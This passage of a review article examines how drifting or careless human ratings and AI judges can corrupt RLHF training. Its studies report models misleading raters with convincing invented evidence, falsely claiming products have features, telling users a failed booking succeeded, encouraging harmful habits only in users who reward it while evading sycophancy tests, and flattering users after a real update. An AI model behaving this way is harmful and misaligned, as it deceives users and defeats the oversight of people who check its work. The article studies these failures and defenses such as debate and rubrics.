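Averaging over many people cancels much of this error, but 63 scientists are too few to show whether there was any drift. The published figures imply a 95% range for the average change that runs from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 1 point. The team would have needed about 200 scientists to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of 0.44 points.

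A separate group of 24 researchers rated all the same ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues argue from this result that repeating the survey doesn't raise scores by itself. The result is also mild evidence against drift, since a general loosening of standards should have raised these scores too. But the group was small, and its results are compatible with a rise of half a point.

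The researchers estimated how much weight scientists gave each criterion by measuring how well each of the eight narrower scores predicted the overall score. They found no significant change in the weights between the two surveys. Clarity, which here meant grammar and word choice, counted about as much as whether the idea addressed the stated problem, and somewhat more than originality. Scientists who liked an idea may have scored it higher on every criterion, so these weights could overstate how much they cared about clarity. The weights are also group averages, so changes in individual scientists' standards could have cancelled out.

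Zhang and colleagues then tested what happens when developers tune a system to ratings from a single occasion. They adjusted an AI judge to match professors' scores from the first survey and had it pick the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, which a developer might well report as progress. But the score for the human idea, which was the same in both surveys, rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

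The tuning may still have worked. Each scientist's correction rested on one repeated idea, and scores for that idea were very noisy. The 95% range for the corrected result runs from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, so the true gain could be larger than the uncorrected 0.29. The experiment does show that a developer can't trust an apparent gain of this size without knowing how much the raters' scores move anyway.

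### Choices between two answers

Comparisons may be steadier than scores, but they also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons between AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, and in 59% of the cases where their first preference had been slight. The experiment was very small, and it was about how much a chatbot should personalise its replies, which is largely a matter of taste.

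In a much larger study, on medical choices rather than AI answers, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw six of the choices repeatedly over three to five sessions within about two weeks, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled. On average, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

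Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each factor in each session. Some people relied more and more on the factor they considered most important, such as the years of life a patient would gain. For another 153 people, the estimates kept shifting. These people may have been changing their minds, but choices made partly at random would also produce shifting estimates. Either way, a model trained on one session usually predicted these people's choices less accurately as time passed.

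Developers can reduce random inconsistency by averaging over raters, as long as the errors are not mostly in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this condition holds. They analysed two existing sets of human ratings. In one, a rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

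Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who assumes that careless and careful raters agree on average could end up with a model that is too permissive.

### Which training labels are at risk

The effect on training depends on what has changed and on what kind of verdict the developer collects.

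| Verdict | Everyone's threshold rises | Raters' weights change | Individual verdicts vary at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Fewer answers pass | Different answers pass | Borderline answers pass or fail by chance |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Scores fall | Answers may change order | Single scores mean little, averages more |
| Choice between two answers | No change | A different answer may win | The same answer usually wins, by less |

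Given the Arena results, a developer who pools thumbs-up/down ratings or scores from 2023 and 2024 is mixing two standards, which can bias a reward model as well as add noise. Suppose raters judged mostly short answers in 2023 and mostly long ones in 2024, and the two sets were equally good. If 80% of the short answers passed but only 70% of the long ones did, because the raters had become stricter, a reward model trained without the dates would learn to penalize length.

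Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, and preferences on Arena stayed steady in 2024, which is reassuring. Their main weakness is that raters' weights can change, and neither the Arena votes nor the scientists' ratings provide good evidence about whether this has happened. Random inconsistency does less damage. In the ibuprofen example, raters whose weights favoured correctness preferred the correct answer in about 73% of comparisons. If they accidentally reversed one choice in five, that share would fall to about 64%, and the reward model would put the answers about 0.57 points apart instead of 1. It would still rank the correct answer first, though developers would need more comparisons to be sure of the ranking.

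If raters' thresholds shift together, the shift can be measured and removed as long as they keep judging something that stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they used only the pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

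The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including harder questions, so its success doesn't prove that the voters had changed. It wouldn't remove a change in how much voters care about different qualities, because a voter who starts to care more about sources will mark down some models and not others. The small trends that remained suggest that most of the change on Arena affected all the models equally. However, if the models had similar strengths and weaknesses, a change in what voters cared about could have affected them all alike and gone undetected.

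## Experiments on training models with fallible human judgments

Raters' mistakes can harm training whether or not conversational AI causes them, and some mistakes favour particular kinds of answer. A model trained on these judgments may learn to give answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

### Errors that raters overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers check language models' answers for errors, such as factual errors, repetition or refusals of reasonable requests. Other crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on these scores would therefore reward answering every question more than answering correctly.

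The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write assertively or cautiously. Since the instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers marked the errors in 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Training a model on the crowdworkers' judgments would therefore steer it away from the more accurate style.

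The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marking is not an independent standard. They also found only preliminary signs that human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. But those models differed in many other ways, so a proper test would compare one model before and after RLHF.

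### Wrong answers that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what developers really want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model. Training can raise the stand-in's scores without making answers more correct, and if people share the stand-in's weaknesses, they will misjudge the new answers too.

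In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model built either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, another model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

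Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
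| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

The raters had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded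 correctness instead, correctness rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

These passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which few people could read in three minutes. The reading results therefore apply to raters who can check only part of the evidence.

### Stories the model could not read

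Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on these experiments and found problems in the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

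The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The model being trained couldn't find the right answer and wouldn't have received more reward for finding it, so it had little to learn except how to persuade.

The programming task had a milder version of the same issue. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would be harder for raters to read.

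They then reran the reading task with the reward model based on Arena votes. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model, and had the trained model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

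To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues brought back the truncated stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories explain most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original version. They attribute that decline entirely to the missing text, but it disappeared while the text was still missing, so the newer model or the reasoning step must have played a part.

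The reanalysis has two larger limits. It covers only one of the three original settings, and no human raters took part. It shows that a better-informed model learns to answer correctly, but not whether people would catch the mistakes the model still makes.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They said that real raters often can't check everything, and that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help working out who was right, and that the original paper never mentions the choice. The omission is serious because the paper presents its setup as standard practice.

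The critics still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, that this has already happened in a commercial product, and that the risk is plausible for future models. But they doubt that ordinary training with paid raters produces effects as large as those in the table.

The original human results also still stand. The raters did have the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The dispute is over how often normal training would produce such models. The flaw is useful for studying declining standards, because a reward model that has never seen the evidence resembles a rater who no longer looks at it. The comparison is imperfect because a real chatbot would usually have the evidence. A closer test would give the full story to the model in training but hide it from the reward model. If the model still learned to answer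 correctly, careless raters would be less dangerous than they seem.

### Training for a satisfied customer

An experiment in a simulated shop comes close to that test, because the assistant sometimes knows the truth and the customer doesn't. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer asks for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

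When the assistant had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed that it did 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figures were 12% and 68%. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers suggest that it could still identify the facts almost as well as before but had stopped reporting them.

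These scenarios are invented and give the model a strong incentive to be dishonest, since the cheapest product with the right feature would please the customer most. Still, they suggest that more information may not keep a model honest if the people it has to please can't check what it tells them.

### Paid raters and users

Companies also train models on feedback from their own users. Paid raters usually follow written guidelines and have no stake in the conversations they judge, whereas users judge answers to their own questions, often with a single click, and may simply be pleased that an answer took their side.

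On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

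OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' verdict and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

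This episode is the clearest evidence from a real product that training on people's approval can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode is also not evidence that users' standards had fallen, since people enjoyed flattery long before chatbots.

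*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar signal, the "love" reactions that users give to a chatbot's messages. A reward model trained on these reactions was very good at predicting how often users would give them to new versions of the chatbot (correlation of 0.95 over ten updates). But the paper warns that, used alone, it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

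Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training could go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tries and fails to book a ticket. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Carroll later advised the reanalysis of the reading experiment, so at least one critic of that experiment takes the general danger seriously.

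In another scenario, people talked to the chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

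When raters are anonymous, a few with poor standards only weaken the majority's influence on the model. But if the model can distinguish between raters, it can learn to behave differently with those few. Paid raters offer some protection because the model usually has no information about them, though Williams and colleagues note that this protection fails when raters hold the conversations themselves.

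The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit user feedback even when very few users give feedback that can be exploited. The share of real people who would give such feedback can't be estimated from these experiments, because the users were language models instructed to give it.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people reward answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three large collections of human comparisons. An AI grader, which matched human graders on about 92% of a sample, scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

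| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is harmless, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The Arena figure for invalid claims is more worrying. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The two collections also contain different questions and answers, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their figures comes from the raters.

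*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Even a weak preference can matter, because training can exaggerate it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the ideal form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β says how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user has made a mistake, every answer that agrees with it gets one score, and every answer that corrects it gets another. Then

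odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

If the model agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training, and the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly, the formula gives these results:

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Agrees after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
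| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

If a small majority of human judgments favor answers that agree with a mistake, training can turn a model's occasional agreement into a habit. A small majority for correction nearly removes it. Real training is less exact, and it would have no agreement to amplify in a model that never agreed with the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, agreement with the user rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

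They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who believes the mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it. The high Arena figure fits this idea. A proper test would have both the people who asked the questions and a group of strangers rate the same answers.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. After this imitation training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average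 of 4.2 points. On a test of personal advice, for instance, OLMo 3's score rose from 53% to 84% after imitation training, then to 88% after preference training.

This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had undergone preference training, which could have introduced people's taste for agreement. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the larger models' developers don't publish their training data. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

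The two sets of results are compatible. In Shapira and colleagues' account, preference training increases sycophancy only where the reward favours agreement, so average sycophancy across many prompts may hardly change. But a developer who sees a model become more sycophantic can't assume that raters have become easier to flatter.

AI judges can produce the same fault without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than playing them down. Giving finished models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points, without further training.

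### Bad verdicts that are hard to detect

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives reason to doubt that developers would notice if raters' judgments got worse. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object to 91% of these swaps. One person praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors.

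The original choices may still have been good. But written reasons like those Wang and colleagues collected from their raters are a poor check on judgment if people can write them just as easily for the opposite choice.

Wu also trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the verdicts at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about a sixth of the verdicts were reversed for the smaller reward model, and about a third for the larger one. Yet moderate damage barely changes the result of the usual test, which is how often the reward model picks the preferred answer. With a tenth of the verdicts reversed, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

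When half the verdicts were reversed, they contained no information about which answer was better. A reward model trained on them was used to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers, but its choices were no better than random ones when scored by a reward model trained on the original verdicts. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The model trained on the half-reversed verdicts also favoured longer answers.

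Which verdicts were wrong mattered as well as how many. Reversing the 30% of verdicts where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Less careful raters would presumably make most of their extra mistakes on close calls. However, a shared change in standards would not be random, and Wu's experiment can't show how easily developers would detect one.

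### How much of the loop researchers have shown

Together, the two links form a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the general form, in which models keep learning from people's preferences while also influencing them. Some steps have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use of conversational AI changes people's standards | Partly shown | A biased AI shifted people's own judgments within a session. Arena voters became stricter, but nobody knows whether AI use was the reason. |
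| People apply the changed standards when they rate answers | Conjectured | Guidelines may protect paid raters. Users who click a thumb have none to follow. |
| Reward models learn raters' mistakes | Shown | Reward models favour long answers and, on some prompts, agreement with a user's error. |
| Training moves the model towards what the reward favours | Shown, but the size is disputed | Shapira and colleagues predicted the direction correctly. Yang and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. |
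| People find the new model's errors harder to catch | Partly shown | Raters accepted more wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but the training was unusual. |
| Using the new model changes people's standards further | Conjectured | Nobody has followed users through successive versions while testing how they judge arguments. |

Even if every step holds, the loop need not run away. Suppose something makes people give fluency one extra unit of weight. Developers train the next model on their verdicts, and using that model adds another k units. The model after that adds k², and so on. If k is between 0 and 1, the total is

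1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Nobody has measured k, which determines how much the original change grows. The change grows by only a quarter if k is 0.2, but becomes five times as large if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or above, the change keeps growing until something else stops it.

The feedback effect could also be negative. At −0.5, a third of the original change would disappear. People who notice that chatbots have become glib may start to give fluency less weight, just as speakers apparently cut back on "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Something similar happened with GPT-4o. Users' clicks probably helped make the model sycophantic, and their complaints and other feedback after the release were among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it.

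To estimate k, researchers could train two versions of a chatbot, one on careful judgments and one on hurried ones, and assign each to a group of people for several months. Both groups would then rate the same new set of answers, and the researchers would train the next version of each chatbot on its group's ratings. If the group with the worse chatbot gave worse ratings, and those ratings produced a worse model, the loop would be real. The researchers could compare the gap across rounds to see whether it was growing.

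## Ways to protect human feedback

Developers can weaken the feedback loop between AI and raters' standards without knowing how strong it is. Some safeguards keep raters' judgment steady, and others reduce the number of verdicts that depend on it. No safeguard works equally well against changes in how good an argument must be for raters to accept it, changes in how much weight they give to each of its qualities, and deference to the AI.

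### Written rules

Rules can keep raters' standards steady by specifying how much each quality should count. Wang and colleagues told their raters to judge answers by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, then by clarity. Raters were to consider length and complexity only if two answers tied on everything else, and to slightly prefer the shorter answer if they couldn't choose.

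Raters should give more weight to how serious mistakes are than to how many there are. If someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship, raters should prefer an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong to one that names the wrong team and gets the rest right. If a question rests on a false premise, they should usually prefer the answer that points this out, which discourages sycophancy.

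The rules also describe each point on the rating scales. A 3 out of 5 for correctness, for instance, means a mix of right and wrong information. These descriptions should slow any drift in the threshold, because raters can compare an answer with the description instead of with answers they have seen recently. Having raters rescore a few unchanged answers would reveal any remaining drift.

Raters seem to have followed the ranking only loosely. Wang and colleagues searched the raters' written reasons for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them, clarity or relevance in 49.5%, and length or detail in 31.2%. This measure is rough, since a rater who praises a "detailed" answer may mean that it is complete, which the rules do reward. The rules also have a gap, because raters should call one answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake,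 but should use the same label for a major difference in readability and formatting.

All the raters had some version of these rules, so their verdicts can't show how much the rules helped. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters and show only one group the ranking of criteria.

A rule that puts correctness first does not help a rater who misses the mistake in the fluent ibuprofen answer. Wang and colleagues' raters would not have judged that answer, because the rules told them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Skipping these requests avoids poor judgments on dangerous topics, but a reward model trained on the data then has to generalize from other topics to medical advice.

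### Rewards that need no opinion

In some fields, developers can train models without human raters. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs its code on a set of tests, and the model gets a reward only if the result is right. The reward therefore doesn't depend on a rater's threshold or weights, or on whether a rater defers to a confident explanation.

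However, an automatic reward can fail if its check is incomplete. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also automatic, but it covered only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that people were more likely to accept. A check on the final answer also ignores the explanation, so a model could earn the full reward for a solution that no student could follow.

Developers can't check the pace of a story or much everyday advice in this way, but they can use written criteria for some of these cases. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can now give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, which lets them apply reward learning to answers that have no automatic check. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might require an answer to say that the drug can raise blood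 pressure. The fluent but wrong answer would fail that criterion.

A rubric of this kind still depends on human judgment, but the judgment comes from one expert with time to think rather than from many people making quick choices. This should reduce both skewed weights and missed errors. However, if the expert forgets a criterion, the judge will overlook it in every answer.

### How much training still depends on people

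The leading companies' documents from 2026 show that they still use people's verdicts, but not how much those verdicts matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's description of the training data and process gives no amounts.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public web data, data from users of the company's products, text generated by earlier models, and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work. It doesn't mention preference judgments. These could be included under one of the listed headings, or they could be outside the scope of a form that mainly covers where content came from.

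For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users and from "human trainers and researchers". It attributes the better alignment of the later GPT-6 Astra partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. The grader in such training could be a person, a reward model, an automatic test or an AI judge, and human opinion would have a different role in each case.

The percentage of training data that comes from humans might be misleading, because even a tiny share of human comparisons can shape the reward for every new answer. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models.

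### Critiques and debate

A rater who can't find an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. The simplest way to help is to have a second model list possible problems with the answer, so that the rater can check a few specific points instead of a whole page. Critiques should therefore help most with errors that raters would otherwise miss. They do less to prevent deference, because a rater who accepts every criticism is deferring to the second AI instead of the first. This may have happened in Costello and colleagues' experiment, when a second AI corrected the first.

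In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers before a judge who may know much less than they do. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Because the models disagree, the judge also can't simply defer to them and has to choose between their answers.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text that they could not read in full. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In a 2024 experiment, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and more persuasive debaters helped more.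 But in another 2024 study, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments had 507 human participants and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their subject. For example, a judge who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might also think US policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Some judges chose between two such statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges questioned a single copy, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

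| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rises in the first and last rows are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result in the third row could be. Judges who read a debate began 10 points behind those with a single adviser and finished 9 points ahead.

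Part of the gain may not have come from the arguments. If everyone in the first row had guessed the second time, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. With only about 90 of these judges, we can't be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when they are combined with people who read a debate before a group discussion, because 61.3% of that larger group chose correctly after the debate, though nearly four in ten were still wrong.

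The group discussions did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before them and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was more useful, since judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments met that threshold. Developers could therefore get more accurate verdicts by discarding the less confident ones, but they would learn little about the hardest questions.

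Debate is unlikely to correct how a judge weighs the qualities of an argument. Someone who cares more about fluency than evidence will tend to favour the more fluent debater, and if developers train the debaters to win, they will learn to exploit that preference. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment that year, debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on an AI's feedback did.

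This kind of help may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to set rewards in training, cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### AI judges

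The same debates helped AI judges less reliably. After reading them, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance.

Developers have good reasons to use AI judges, because human verdicts are slow, expensive and often poor. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that language models, trained people and 165 crowdworkers gave to texts from published research. The models agreed with the trained people about as well as the trained people agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed less with the trained people. However, the labelling tasks came with a detailed rulebook, which judges of everyday advice rarely have.

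Using AI judges also doesn't remove human standards from training. Many of these models were trained with RLHF, so they start with preferences that earlier raters rewarded. Keeping the same judge protects against a moving threshold, and the AI judges in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were steadier than people when the source labels changed. But keeping the same judge also preserves the earlier raters' mistakes, and when developers replace it with a newer model, they may bring in newer raters' standards.

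AI judges also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled two widely used datasets, tends to prefer its own answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers then added an explanation that supported the answer and changed nothing else.

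| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and on average their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. In signal detection theory terms, their threshold for accepting an answer had fallen. Overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

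The persuasive arguments worked no better than the ordinary ones, much as Marusich and colleagues found with people. Empty text formatted as an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so they were responding to the explanations' content about the answer, not just to the added text. When they saw explanations, 12 of the 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more.

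Persuasive explanations could mislead the judges even on easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves, but the explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative raised the number of wrong answers they rejected by 25%, and telling them to answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effects varied a lot. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

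The danger for training depends partly on whether the judge sees one answer or two. If both answers in a comparison come with explanations, an equal drop in the judge's threshold for accepting an argument should cancel out. If only one does, the explanation gives that answer an advantage, and the model in training learns to justify everything it says.

### Judges that check themselves

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two remedies for seven known biases in AI judges, including preferences for long, confident or neatly formatted answers. The first warns the judge about the bias before it compares the answers. The second has the judge review its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. The second remedy improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. It raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on the test for length bias from 76.4% to 91.6%.

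Reviewing worked less well in a test where the wrong answer cited invented research and the correct answer did not.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Reviewed its verdict | Warned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

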